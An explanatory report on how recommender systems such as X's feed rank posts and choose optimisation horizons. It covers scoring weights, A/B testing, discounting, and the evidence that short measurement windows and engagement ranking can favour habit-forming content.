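# Optimisation horizons in recommender systems and why they tend to lengthen

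## How a feed is ranked and tested

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a user from a large pool. Such systems choose the films on a streaming service's home page, the products a shop suggests at the checkout and the posts in a social media feed. The pool is too large for anyone to look through, so the order determines most of what people see. The software orders items by giving each one a score for how good it would be to show it. Someone has to decide what that score measures, which could be a click, an evening of watching, or a subscription that is still running next year.

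### One request, from pool to screen

X, formerly Twitter, is the large platform whose ranking is easiest to study, because the company has published much of its ranking code, first in 2023 and again in 2025 and 2026. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced the 2025 release backwards from the finished For You feed and found four stages. Candidate sourcing gathers about 1,700 posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from other accounts whose posts match the user's past interests. Ranking scores each post. Filtering, which happens both before and after ranking, removes posts that are too old, already seen by the user or flagged for safety. Mixing then arranges the remaining posts and the advertisements in the feed.

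*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) reconstructs the ranking stage of X's 2023 algorithm. A small, fast model first thinned out roughly 1,500 candidate posts. A large neural network then used several thousand facts about the user, the author and the post to estimate how likely the user was to reply to each candidate, repost it, like it, and so on. The version that X released in January 2026 uses a transformer, the kind of network behind language models. According to Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code*, it works from the last 128 posts the user engaged with, and the average user sees 20 to 30 posts a day. That user is very unlikely to see a post ranked two-hundredth.

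X is a useful example because it has released ranking code, while most other large platforms keep their ranking designs confidential, but its disclosure is incomplete. Bekavac and Mayer counted 13 places where the running code depended on a model, list or setting missing from the 2025 release. They also noted that outsiders cannot confirm that the disclosed code is the code that runs. The August 2026 release added the working weights for ranking. X still withheld the systems that use its language model, Grok, to predict rule-breaking, according to Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*.

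### The score

The probabilities have to become one number before the software can sort the posts. X multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here p₁ is the predicted probability that the user takes the first kind of action if the feed shows the post, and w₁ is the value the platform puts on that action. The other terms work the same way, so the sum is the expected value to the platform of showing the post once, in the same units as the weights.

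Li and Gao distinguish the probabilities from the weights. The probabilities are forecasts of how users will react, and later behaviour can prove them wrong. The weights are the platform's judgement of what each reaction is worth, so data on how often people reply cannot show how much a reply ought to count.

Suppose two posts compete for the same slot. Post A makes a provocative claim, and post B is an attractive photograph. The probabilities below are invented, but the weights are X's, from 2023 and August 2026.

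| | Reply | Repost | Like | Score with 2026 weights | Score with 2023 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight in 2026 | 5 | 1 | 0.5 | | |
| Weight in 2023 | 13.5 | 1 | 0.5 | | |
| Post A, probability | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.235 | 0.575 |
| Post B, probability | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.260 | 0.345 |

With the 2026 weights, post A, the provocative claim, scores 5 × 0.04 + 1 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.235. Post B, the photograph, scores 5 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.06 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.260, so it ranks first. With the 2023 weights, post A ranks first by a wide margin. The user, the posts and the forecasts are the same in both cases. The only difference is the weight on a reply, which fell from 27 times the weight on a like to 10 times.

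A single pair of posts can exaggerate how much the choice of weights matters. Li and Gao applied the 2026 weights to their reconstruction of the 2023 system, using posts about the 2024 US election. The new ordering was almost identical to the old one, with a rank correlation of 0.995 (1 means no change).

Some weights are negative. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian trade-press report on the August release, lists −234 for reporting a post and +20 for sharing it by copying its link. Readers soon took this to mean that one report cancels 468 likes, and X's developers added a note to correct them. The weight multiplies the predicted chance that this viewer will report the post, and that chance is on average more than a thousand times smaller than the chance of a like. A rare action therefore needs a large weight to affect the score noticeably. If the photograph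 in the example had a 1-in-5,000 chance of being reported, its score would fall by about 0.047, putting it below post A.

The feed shows the posts with the highest scores, after some adjustments. Antipov reports that X multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow by 0.75. It also lowers the score of each additional post by the same author, though never to less than a quarter of its original value, and then reorders the list so that neighbouring posts are less alike. So although the system is built on predicted reactions, its developers have also written in preferences about the feed as a whole.

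### Learning from logs

The model learns to make these forecasts from records of past behaviour. Each time the feed shows a post, the platform logs the post, the user who saw it, and what the user did next. Each showing gives one training example for every kind of action, such as replying or liking, labelled 1 if the user took that action and 0 if not. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts the model so that its probabilities fit the outcomes in a very large number of these examples.

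A common measure of the fit is the logarithmic loss, which depends only on the predicted probability and whether the user replied, not on whether they enjoyed replying. If the model gave a reply a probability of 0.04 and the user did reply, the penalty is −ln 0.04, or about 3.2. If the user did not reply, it is −ln 0.96, or about 0.04. Over many showings, the average penalty is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true frequencies, so that about 4 in 100 posts given a 4% chance of a reply do get one.

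Designers also choose which actions to log and how to count them. The actions logged by Pinterest, where users browse and collect images, include opening an image for a closer look, saving it, clicking through and downloading it. Antipov writes that X counts a report or a block towards ranking only if the person saw the post in the home feed, so that a group sharing a link in a chat cannot lower the post's ranking by reporting it in bulk.

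Platforms retrain their models on fresh logs because tastes change and new posts arrive. Those logs record reactions to the posts the previous version selected. They contain no evidence of whether anyone would have liked a post it didn't select, unless the platform fills some places in the feed at random. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues note in *Evaluating for the Long Term* (2026) that a system which trains on the data it collects will keep changing even if no engineer touches it.

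### Testing one version against another

Training fits the probabilities, but people choose the weights, the candidate sources, and the penalty for a second post by the same author. On large platforms, they usually check these choices with an A/B test, an experiment that randomly assigns users to the current version or a modified one. The two groups are therefore alike on average in everything else, so a large enough difference in their behaviour can be attributed to the modification.

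The gap needed to show a real difference between the groups depends on the number of users. Suppose each group has a million users, and on a given day 50.0% of the first group and 50.2% of the second open the app. Chance alone typically produces a gap of about 0.07 percentage points, so a gap of 0.2 is probably real. With ten thousand users in each group, the typical chance gap would be 0.7 points, and a gap of 0.2 could easily be chance. Platforms with hundreds of millions of users can therefore detect changes too small for any user to notice.

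Platforms with over 10 million monthly users run between 10,000 and more than 100,000 of these tests a year, according to Sigerson and colleagues' write-up of a workshop of 26 specialists from 15 platforms and 4 universities. A typical test lasts between three days and three months. Many teams choose an "overall evaluation criterion" beforehand, a single metric for judging whether a change has succeeded. When deciding whether to launch, teams weigh the measured effect alongside costs and considerations that the metric leaves out.

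This second layer selects among systems much as the ranking formula selects among posts. A model may have been trained only on likes and replies, but if staff keep launching the versions that bring people back more often and discard the others, the product will gradually get better at bringing people back, even though the score has no term for it. To know what a platform optimises, one therefore needs to know not only the ranking code but also which metric decides the tests and after how many days it is measured.

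### Engagement, time spent and retention

The metrics in these tests measure different things, though people often call them all "engagement". In this report, engagement means single recorded actions on an item, such as a click, like, comment or view. Time spent is the number of minutes a person uses the service. Retention is whether users keep coming back, and platforms often track it by counting daily active users (DAU), the number of different people who use the service on a given day. Weekly and monthly active users (WAU and MAU) are the same count over a week or a month.

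Engagement, retention and daily active use can diverge. Someone who writes forty furious replies in one evening and then deletes the app generates a lot of engagement but no retention. Reading the feed in silence for five minutes every morning makes a person a daily active user, but with almost no engagement.

Retention is also much harder to learn from. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Pinterest, defines retention as whether the user comes back and is active within a set time after a recommendation. It describes such signals as sparse, delayed and only partly attributable to any earlier recommendation. If a user looks at thirty images on Monday and returns on Thursday, the log holds thirty sets of reactions and one return, and it doesn't show which image, if any, led the user to come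 back.

Sigerson and colleagues report that the workshop's participants all agreed that platforms put long-term business outcomes first and that ordinary experiments are too short to observe them. They describe the standard problem as using seven days of clicks, comments and return visits to predict how a ranking change will affect daily active users over six months. A short-run measure used this way is called a proxy metric. How well it works depends on how closely the first week resembles the rest of the six months.

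The most direct way to measure a change's long-run effect is a holdout, a group of users who go without the change for months or years while everyone else gets it. Comparing the two groups later shows the effect without extrapolation. However, engineers must keep the old version working, and if the change was an improvement, people in the holdout miss out on it. Sigerson and colleagues report that platforms mostly reserve long holdouts for their most consequential changes, so the results are a poor sample of changes in general. Some holdouts also compare the old product with one that keeps receiving updates, in which case the difference between the groups reflects the whole series of changes and cannot be attributed to the first alone.

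### Habit

A person may come back to a service because it was good last time, or because they always open it on the bus. The second case is a habit, a response that past repetition has made more likely, usually in the setting where the repetition took place. Sitting on the bus, or a dull moment in a meeting, prompts them to reach for their phone with little or no thought.

Habit is separate from liking. Most people brush their teeth every night without liking it, and someone who loves opera may go only once a year. A habit can also outlast the enjoyment that started it, as when someone keeps opening an app that stopped being interesting months ago. Habit also differs from clinical addiction, which clinicians diagnose by looking for impaired control over the behaviour and persistence despite serious harm. Many habits are useful, most are harmless, and people can usually drop them with some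 effort.

A platform's dashboard doesn't show these differences. The reader who finds the morning feed worth five minutes and the one who opens it without thinking each add one to the day's count of active users. A click is recorded the same way whether or not the user was glad of it afterwards. Later behaviour might distinguish some of these cases, since a disappointed user may gradually stop visiting over several weeks, but only if the platform is still measuring by then. A recommendation has effects within seconds and may still have them a year later, but the ranking formula and the A/B test both include effects only up to some cutoff. Over what period should a platform measure the value of a recommendation, and what follows from that choice?

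## What an optimisation horizon is

An optimisation horizon is the period over which a recommendation's consequences count towards an objective. For example, a video might make someone laugh tonight, bring them back tomorrow, and contribute to their decision to delete the app three months later. A one-minute horizon includes only the laugh, while a one-week horizon also includes the return but not the deletion. A given day is inside the horizon if losing the user on that day because of the recommendation would lower the number the platform is trying to maximise.

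Different parts of a platform's business try to maximise different numbers, which rarely share a horizon. Much confusion about whether a feed is "short-term" or "long-term" comes from treating four periods as one: a model's prediction window, a reinforcement learning system's planning horizon, an experiment's evaluation window, and the period over which the firm judges its business.

### The four periods

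The prediction window is the time after a recommendation in which the platform records the outcome that a model learns to predict. For a like, it is usually seconds or minutes, but engineers can make it longer. *A Long-term Value Prediction Framework In Video Ranking* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes three windows for the same video on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping app. Follows and comments measure the video's immediate value. A session-level label adds up the time the user then spends on later videos before leaving the app, up to a cap. A third label adds up viewing of the same creator's videos over seven days. The team chose seven days because users' interest in a creator tended to level off after about a week, so a longer window would have slowed training for little gain. Even the seven-day label is incomplete until the week is over.

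In reinforcement learning, software adjusts how it makes choices in order to raise the total reward that follows them, including rewards that arrive after later choices. The planning horizon is how far ahead that total extends. A model with a seven-day prediction window forecasts one outcome of one recommendation, while a planning system also values a recommendation for what it makes possible afterwards. It might show a listener unfamiliar jazz tonight because, if the listener likes it, there will be more to recommend next week.

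The evaluation window is the period over which an experiment measures a change before the platform decides whether to keep it. Sigerson and colleagues report that a social media platform may need less than a week, while a travel site, whose customers book rarely, has to wait much longer. In *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023) tested a new ranking method on Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, and compared users with and without it for more than 100 days. Users with the new method opened the app more often, and the difference grew until about day 100, when it settled at 0.45%. A two-week test would have caught only the start of that rise, although some of the rise came from the system continuing to learn during the test.

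The firm judges its business over an even longer period. According to Sigerson and colleagues, platforms usually monitor their long-term outcomes quarterly, if not annually. Good results over the other three periods do not guarantee good results over this one. A company can sincerely aim for subscriptions next year while every model it runs predicts only what users will do in the next minute.

### The discounted sum

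Only the planning horizon has a standard mathematical form. Write r₀ for the reward straight after a recommendation, r₁ for the reward one step later, and so on. A reward is a number that designers attach to an outcome, such as 1 for a purchase and 0 for anything else. The system then tries to maximise the expected value, meaning the average over the ways the user might respond, of

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

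G is the total, called the return. The discount factor, γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1. Each reward's weight is γ times the weight of the one before. With γ = 0.9, an immediate reward counts in full, a reward one step later counts at 90%, and a reward ten steps later counts at about 35%. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a learner is short-sighted when γ is close to zero and gives future rewards more weight when γ is close to one.

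This sum never ends, but it has an effective horizon. If every step gives a reward of 1, the total is 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, the total is 10, the same as ten steps at full weight and nothing afterwards. *POMRL* (2022), a paper on how far ahead a learner should plan, uses 1/(1 − γ) as its effective planning horizon.

| Discount factor γ | Effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ) | Steps holding 95% of the weight | Weight of a reward 30 steps later |
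|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 14 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 29 | 0.04 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 59 | 0.21 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 299 | 0.74 |

The third column uses a different convention, from *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), in which the effective horizon is the number of steps that holds all but some small share of the total weight. When that share is 5%, the horizon is about three times as long as under the 1/(1 − γ) rule. Both conventions are reasonable, but a stated horizon is hard to interpret without knowing which one was used. In *Optimizing Long-term Value for Auction-Based Recommender Systems via On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Bhandari and colleagues (2023) gave their advertising system at Meta an "effective time horizon" of 15 days and a discount factor of about 0.8 per day, reasoning that 0.8 to the power of 15 is about 0.03, which is close enough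 to zero to ignore. By the 1/(1 − γ) rule, the same system has a horizon of 5 days.

As the discount factor γ rises, a system can switch to a delayed option and then switch back. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of an option with rewards of 0, then 50, then −50, which is worth 50γ − 50γ². Suppose the alternative is a single immediate reward of 5. With γ = 0, the delayed option is worth 0, so the system chooses the alternative. With γ = 0.5, the delayed option is worth 12.5, so the system prefers it. With γ = 0.95, it is worth only about 2.4, because the loss has almost the same weight as the gain, and the system returns to the alternative. If a recommendation brings a benefit next week and a harm next month, extending the horizon from a day to a week can therefore make the choice worse by the standard of the longest horizon.

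The discount factor, γ, need not reflect how much a company values the future. If rewards have an upper limit, keeping γ below 1 makes the infinite sum finite and ensures that several standard learning methods converge. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists alternatives to discounting: a fixed number of steps, an episode that ends at some event such as the user's leaving, or the long-run average reward per step. A lower γ can also help when data is scarce. A learner that has seen few examples makes unreliable estimates of distant rewards, and according to *POMRL* it can do better by planning with a lower γ than the one its designers use to judge the result. So a company that cares about next year might still use a γ of 0.8.

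### What counts as a step

The formula gives the horizon in steps, and the designers decide what a step is. With γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 steps, which is 50 minutes if each step is a 30-second video, or more than three months if each step is a daily visit.

Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) at VK, a Russian internet company, used a short horizon in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction*. They trained a music recommender on a public dataset, with one track as the step and γ = 0.9, which gives an effective horizon of ten tracks, or perhaps half an hour. The reward for a track was 1 for a like plus up to 0.1 for the share of the track the user listened to. The sum of rewards also stops when the unbroken run of recommended tracks ends, whatever the discount factor. The researchers describe their aim as long-term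 user satisfaction. Their horizon is longer than that of a model that predicts a single track, but it leaves out anything that happens a week later.

Cai and colleagues measured the horizon in sessions at Kuaishou. A session runs from opening the app to leaving it, and may contain many requests for more videos. They designed the system to minimise the gaps between sessions, with a discount factor of 1 from one request to the next and 0.95 at the end of each session. If they had applied 0.95 to every request, the user's return after a session of 50 requests would have carried only 8% of its full weight, and the return after a second such session less than 1%. The effective horizon was instead 20 sessions, which is ten days for someone who opens the app twice a day and almost five months for someone who opens it once a week.

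Xu and colleagues avoided this at Meta by tying the discount to the calendar. Each step was 24 hours, so if three days passed between a user's interactions, they applied the discount three times. An older design, from the Chinese retailer JD.com, had uneven steps. In *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems*, Zou, Song and colleagues (2019) made each item in the feed a step, and built the reward from clicks, how far the user scrolled, and how soon the user came back. One step might take four seconds, and the next might include a weekend away from the app.

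### What makes a system myopic

A system is myopic if its training objective counts only the immediate outcome of each recommendation (γ = 0 in the formula). Models that predict the next click or the next track are usually myopic. So are bandits, algorithms that experiment to find the best choice but treat each occasion as separate from later ones.

Mazoure, Mineiro and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Long-Term Metrics in Recommendation Systems using Short-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, split a shop's monthly sales into three factors to show what such a system misses:

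sales per month = (sales per recommendation) × (recommendations per session) × (sessions per month)

A myopic system maximises the first factor even when this lowers the other two. In an example from Mazoure and colleagues, shoppers visit up to five times a month and see two recommendations each time. A myopic learner finds two products that sell half the time and shows nothing else. Shoppers never discover what else the shop stocks, so they don't come back when they need it. A second learner plans over the whole session and makes a sale in every one, but it also gets fewer sessions than it could have. The best policy gives up some immediate sales to show shoppers what they might want later. The second learner isn't strictly myopic, because it plans beyond the next recommendation, but its horizon ends when the shopper leaves, which they still consider too short.

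Their paper also shows that a bandit that does no planning will make the same choices as the best far-sighted planner if its reward for each recommendation includes a bonus equal to the expected total of all later rewards, given the state in which the recommendation leaves the user. In practice the bonus has to be estimated, and Mazoure and colleagues begin by estimating it from the behaviour of the existing system. The result makes horizons harder to identify from the outside, because a learner's horizon depends on what goes into its reward as well as on how many steps it plans. The same applies to a ranking formula like X's. If staff set the weight on a reply by working out how much replies contribute to use over the next year, the score will carry some information about that year, even though it contains only predictions of immediate actions.

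### What the horizon is not

The horizon covers time after a recommendation, while the user's history covers time before it, and their lengths can be very different. A model that uses five years of someone's viewing to predict the next click is still myopic. X's current model uses 128 past engagements to predict how someone will react to a post right now. The Kuaishou system planned over about 20 sessions, using summary statistics and the user's behaviour in just the previous three requests.

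A model's optimisation horizon is separate from how often engineers retrain it. Meta retrained its advertising system every 12 hours, while the system estimated purchases and other conversions over two weeks. Frequent retraining keeps a model up to date with people's behaviour, but doesn't change which consequences count towards its objective.

The discount factor is part of the system and doesn't measure how patient its users are. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) contrasts the formula's constant discount with the behaviour of people and animals, who often discount rewards steeply over short delays and less steeply over longer ones. A person may therefore decide at noon to go to bed at eleven, and at eleven prefer another video. With a constant γ this reversal can't happen, because each extra step of delay reduces a reward by the same proportion. A platform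 could have a very long horizon and still owe much of its use to people's short-term impatience.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a platform trains several click predictors and keeps the one that leads to the most daily active users after six months. The choice among them has a six-month horizon, even though each predictor is myopic. If clickbait wins clicks in the first week but drives people away by the fourth month, training will favour it and selection will count against it. Training shapes the predictor in more detail, since it fits a large number of parameters to clicks, while selection can only pick from the versions that engineers built. Even so, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, showed that adding an outer learning loop can reveal incentives that the inner learner had seemed to lack.

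If the platform instead follows the usual practice and forecasts the six-month figure from the first seven days, it has a long target and a short evaluation window. Participants in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues wrote up said that a ranking change on social media takes around a month to have half its final effect on daily active users. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, about 15% of it has appeared after seven days. Scaling up that early figure would miss a harm that begins in the third month.

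A model that predicts whether a user will return tomorrow has a short horizon, even though it concerns retention. Cai and colleagues note that the industry commonly uses "retention" for next-day return. The word describes the behaviour the platform counts, but the horizon is the length of time over which the platform counts it. Here that is one day, much longer than the window for a click. The model isn't myopic, because tomorrow's return is not an immediate outcome, but it gives no credit for anything after tomorrow. A user who comes back tomorrow and quits later that week produces the same label as one who stays for years.

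Cai and colleagues used simulated users to compare something close to this with a longer horizon. With γ = 0, which counted only the gap before the next session, the average gap was 2.00 days and next-day retention was 59.6%. With γ = 0.9, which also counted later gaps, the average gap was 1.96 days and next-day retention was 60.1%. These small differences show that the two objectives can produce different behaviour, but because they come from a simulator, they are weak evidence of how large the difference would be for real people.

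The hardest case is a reward for deeper sessions that a platform adopts because deeper sessions predict retention. Wang and colleagues built one at Pinterest, a discounted sum of the saves, downloads and screenshots that follow a recommendation within the same session. They chose it after studying people who had used Pinterest on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% of these people used it on at least three days in each of the next two weeks, and deep exploration on the day between these two periods was among the best predictors of that change. The team then tested the new ranking for three to four weeks, and set the weight on the reward to improve retention without reducing immediate engagement.

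So the reward has a session-length horizon, the analysis behind it looked two weeks ahead, and the test lasted up to four weeks. The ranking model learns only over the session-length horizon. If a recommendation led to a long session but then made the user stay away for a month, the model would still receive the full reward. The people who picked the reward and tuned its weight took the longer periods into account, but their choices remain accurate only while deep sessions keep predicting what they predicted in the study. Wang and colleagues call the evidence linking deeper sessions to faster return observational rather than causal. People who were already about to use Pinterest more might also have explored more deeply.

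A related reward from the same project, which penalised images that users opened and abandoned in under a second, shows why the later check matters. In its first test, the overall figures for the home feed improved. But when the team kept measuring, they found that retention was falling among users outside Pinterest's core group. They lowered the threshold for those users to half a second before launching the reward again.

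## Why a short window can reward habit-forming content

A ranking model that predicts only clicks does not count later visits, but it can still favour habit-forming content. This is content that raises later use by building a routine or craving, whether or not the user values it on reflection. The problem can therefore arise before a platform begins to optimise for retention.

A recommender trained on a short window can fill a feed with habit-forming content even though its objective has no term for habit. A habit may form so fast that the extra use falls inside the measurement window. The model may be trained on data from people who already have the habit. Or the features that make a post hard to scroll past may also bring people back. None of these explanations requires a model that optimises for later use, or staff who want the result.

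### A habit that pays back early

In a hypothetical example, a platform judges three items by the extra minutes of use each one causes, compared with a neutral item in the same slot. A clickbait headline adds 10 minutes today, while the reader looks for the promised revelation, then reduces use by 1 minute a day for 20 days because the reader trusts the feed less. A quiz with a daily streak, the habit-forming item, adds 6 minutes today and 1.5 minutes a day for the next 20 days. A good cookery lesson, the useful item, adds 4 minutes today and half a minute a day for the next 180 days because the user keeps finding the service worth opening.

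| Period counted | Clickbait | Habit-forming quiz | Useful lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| 7 days | 4 | 15 | 7 |
| 28 days | −10 | 36 | 17.5 |
| 181 days | −10 | 36 | 94 |

The platform will choose the clickbait if it counts only today, and the quiz if it counts a week. The lesson doesn't catch up with the quiz until day 64 after the recommendation, so any A/B test that lasts from three days to nine weeks, which covers most of the usual range, would lead the platform to choose the quiz.

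So a platform can lengthen its window, get rid of its clickbait and still not promote the useful item. Suppose staff notice that misleading headlines are driving people away, and they extend their tests from one day to seven. They solve that problem, but they replace an item that users soon resent with one that users keep opening, possibly for reasons those users wouldn't endorse.

The lesson eventually overtakes the quiz only because the streak's effect ends after 20 days. If the habit lasted 59 days or more, the lesson would never catch up within its own 180 days. If the habit never faded, the quiz would stay ahead over any window. Lengthening the window therefore corrects for habits that wear off sooner than usefulness does. A lasting habit would remain a problem even with a ten-year horizon, because the platform is counting minutes.

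This mechanism also depends on the platform counting later use. A prediction window of a few minutes covers only the first row of the table, where clickbait wins. The quiz gains its advantage when the platform includes a week of use in a training label or, more commonly, in the test that decides which version to launch.

### Learning from people who already have the habit

A predictor of immediate clicks can also favour habit-forming content because of whose clicks are in its logs. Suppose people with a habit of opening celebrity gossip click on it 30% of the time, while everyone else clicks on it 10% of the time. Both groups click on a useful post 15% of the time. For a person without the gossip habit, the useful post is the better choice even if only clicks matter.

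Now suppose the predictor doesn't distinguish between users, and simply learns the average click rate over all the impressions in the log (an impression is one showing of one item). If q is the share of gossip impressions that went to people with the habit, the average rate for gossip is

0.30q + 0.10(1 − q) = 0.10 + 0.20q

This exceeds 0.15 once q exceeds a quarter. The predictor then ranks gossip above the useful post for everyone, including people who are more likely to click on the useful post.

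q can exceed a quarter even when fewer than a quarter of users have the habit, because q is a share of impressions and people with the habit see more of the feed. If one user in ten has the habit, and those users scroll through four times as many posts as the others, they account for about 31% of impressions. Gossip then averages 0.16, which is enough for the recommender to choose it. The forecast is accurate, and this choice does maximise total clicks, but nine users in ten get the post they like less.

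The process can also reinforce itself, because people without the habit may form it when the feed shows them gossip, and their later clicks then raise the average. Below the threshold, the same software shows everyone the useful post, and few new habits form. Two platforms with identical code and content could therefore settle into different feeds because one started with more gossip readers.

Personalisation weakens the argument considerably. A predictor that can tell the two groups apart by their past clicks would show gossip to the people with the habit and the useful post to everyone else. The distortion would then mainly affect newcomers, because they have little history and the model has to rely on what other users did. For the people with the habit, the forecast of 30% is correct, but we can't tell from a log of clicks whether they like gossip or are still responding to what the feed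 showed them last month.

The argument also takes the first habits as given. They might come from an older version of the feed, another app, or reading magazines in waiting rooms. The click predictor spreads and maintains a habit that already exists.

### Attraction now and return later

The posts that attract people now may also tend to be the ones that build habits. If so, choosing posts with high scores will make habit-forming posts more common in the feed than in the pool of candidates. Animal breeders know that selecting for one trait also shifts others correlated with it.

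The shift can be large even though the platform has never measured habit-forming power. Suppose that predicted clicks and habit-forming power each follow a bell curve across the pool of posts, with a modest correlation of 0.3. The top 1% of posts by predicted clicks average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean for clicks, so they will average about 0.3 × 2.7 = 0.8 standard deviations above the mean for habit-forming power.

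If the correlation were −0.3, the same selection would lower habit-forming power by the same amount. The direction of the effect therefore depends on the sign of the correlation, which seems to differ between kinds of content. Spam, misleading headlines and other bait attract clicks and then disappoint, and platforms that demoted them have usually seen long-run retention rise. Nudity, insults and fiercely partisan posts also attract clicks, but demoting them has often lowered retention. This drop doesn't prove that the content is habit-forming, since people may come back for partisan posts because they want to read them.

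Content that attracts people immediately can raise or lower their later use, depending on the content. Across all ranking changes, short-run and long-run effects agree more often than not, which suggests that selecting for immediate attraction will usually raise later use too. This agreement does not show how much of the later use is habit.

### Ranked and chronological feeds

The broadest test of the overlap is to replace the ranked feed with a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first regardless of predicted engagement. If ranking only brought forward reactions that people would have had anyway, or wore out their patience, people with a chronological feed should come back at least as often as people with a ranked one.

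Users come back less when their feed is chronological rather than ranked for engagement. Around the 2020 US election, Meta worked with academic researchers to give randomly chosen participants a chronological feed for three months. Time spent fell by about 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Twitter kept 1% of its users on a chronological feed for years after it introduced ranking in 2016. Insiders estimate that engagement ranking typically raises daily active users by between 1% and 9% in the long run, and time spent by at least 10%.

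A 2018 Facebook experiment gives better evidence about timing. Engineers removed most of the ranking but kept some rules, such as those for varying posts and limiting harmful ones. People reacted to fewer posts right away, but the time they spent on the service fell gradually. After ten days, engagement was down about 20%, while time spent was down only 3% and still falling. This is roughly what one would expect if people had been opening Facebook out of habit and the habit was wearing off, or if they needed a couple of weeks to notice that the feed had got worse.

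These experiments give good support to one part of the argument, that ranking by immediate reactions can raise use over months, but they can't show why. Ranking might build habits, or it might just find better posts. Switching to a chronological feed also changes many things at once. In the 2020 experiment, for example, the switch raised the share of political posts by 15% on Facebook and 5% on Instagram, and some participants may have left because of the politics. To isolate the effect of habit, a platform would need to vary how habit-forming the posts are while keeping their immediate appeal the same, which switching to a chronological feed doesn't do.

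### Rational addiction and a test of it

In the theory of rational addiction, which the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy set out in 1988, a good is habit-forming if consuming it today raises a person's demand for it tomorrow. The consumer knows this and plans accordingly, and the habit need not be harmful. One person might take up the piano and accept some dull months because playing becomes more rewarding with practice. Another might take up smoking, having judged that the pleasure is worth the later harm. If people used social media in this way, habit-forming content would be no more worrying than anything else they knowingly choose.

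Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, built a model that includes rational addiction as a special case, and then ran an experiment to see how far real users depart from it. The model gives each person a stock of habit, s, which carries over from one period to the next:

next period's s = ρ × (s + x)

Here x is the time the person spends on social media in the current period, and ρ (rho) is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much of the stock survives. A larger stock makes another hour more attractive. The model adds two departures from rationality. Temptation in the moment makes people use social media more than they would have chosen in advance, and inattention makes them act as if no habit were building up. Without them, the model reduces to Becker and Murphy's.

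The experiment ran in the spring and summer of 2020 with about 2,000 American adults. They installed an app that checked every five seconds what was on their phone's screen. The researchers focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which the average participant used for a total of 153 minutes a day. They offered a randomly chosen quarter of the participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from this use over three weeks.

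While the payments lasted, this group used the apps for 56 minutes a day less than the others, a drop of 39%. After the payments stopped, the group still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less over the next three weeks, and for 12 minutes a day less over the three weeks after that. If use depended only on current incentives, the gap should have closed when the payments stopped.

Estimates by Allcott and colleagues give a rough idea of how soon a habit leads to more use, assuming that extra use builds a habit in the same way as reduced use weakens one. An extra minute a day for three weeks leads to about 0.34 extra minutes a day over the following three weeks, and some of that extra use renews the habit. Extending their equations to later periods gives an effect that shrinks by a little over a third every three weeks, with the later use adding up to almost as much as the original extra time.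 Nearly 60% of this later use comes within six weeks, and more than 80% within twelve. The earlier quiz example depends on a habit like this, which produces most of its extra use within the length of a long A/B test and then fades.

The researchers had told participants about the payments three weeks in advance, which let them test whether people plan around their habits. People who plan this way would start cutting down early, because a weaker habit makes it easier to earn the money later. The model predicted an early cut of 16 minutes a day if participants paid full attention to their habits. In the second half of the waiting period, the actual cut was 2 minutes, too small to distinguish from zero. Yet participants forecast well how long the effect of the payments would last. They knew about the habit but mostly didn't act on that knowledge, which counts against the fully rational version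 of the theory.

To measure temptation, the researchers used a separate treatment that gave a random 60% of participants the option to set daily time limits for each app, with no payment for doing so. Use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks, and in the final weeks 78% of the people with this option still had limits that would have cut into their usual use. People who always do what they planned would have no reason to set such limits. Using a model that combines both treatments, the researchers estimate that self-control problems account for 48 of the 153 daily minutes, or 31%. About half of this is the direct effect of temptation, and the other half arises because giving in today strengthens the habit, which makes it harder to stop tomorrow.

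Averages hide large differences between people. In *Digital addiction*, a later policy brief, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report that self-control problems account for more than 100 minutes a day for 13% of participants and less than 10 minutes for 22%. A distribution this uneven could let a minority of heavy users dominate a platform's logs. The brief also stresses that a habit alone needn't make anyone worse off, since it can reflect learning or an investment that brings benefits later.

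The study never varied the ranking, which greatly limits what it can show about recommender systems. All participants used the ordinary apps with their ordinary feeds, and some of the recorded time was web browsing. The results are good evidence that using these apps is habit-forming, but they don't show whether some posts build habits more than others, or whether ranking selects those posts. The persistence of the effect also has more than one possible explanation. For instance, a person who posts less for three weeks may hear less from friends and so have less reason to return.

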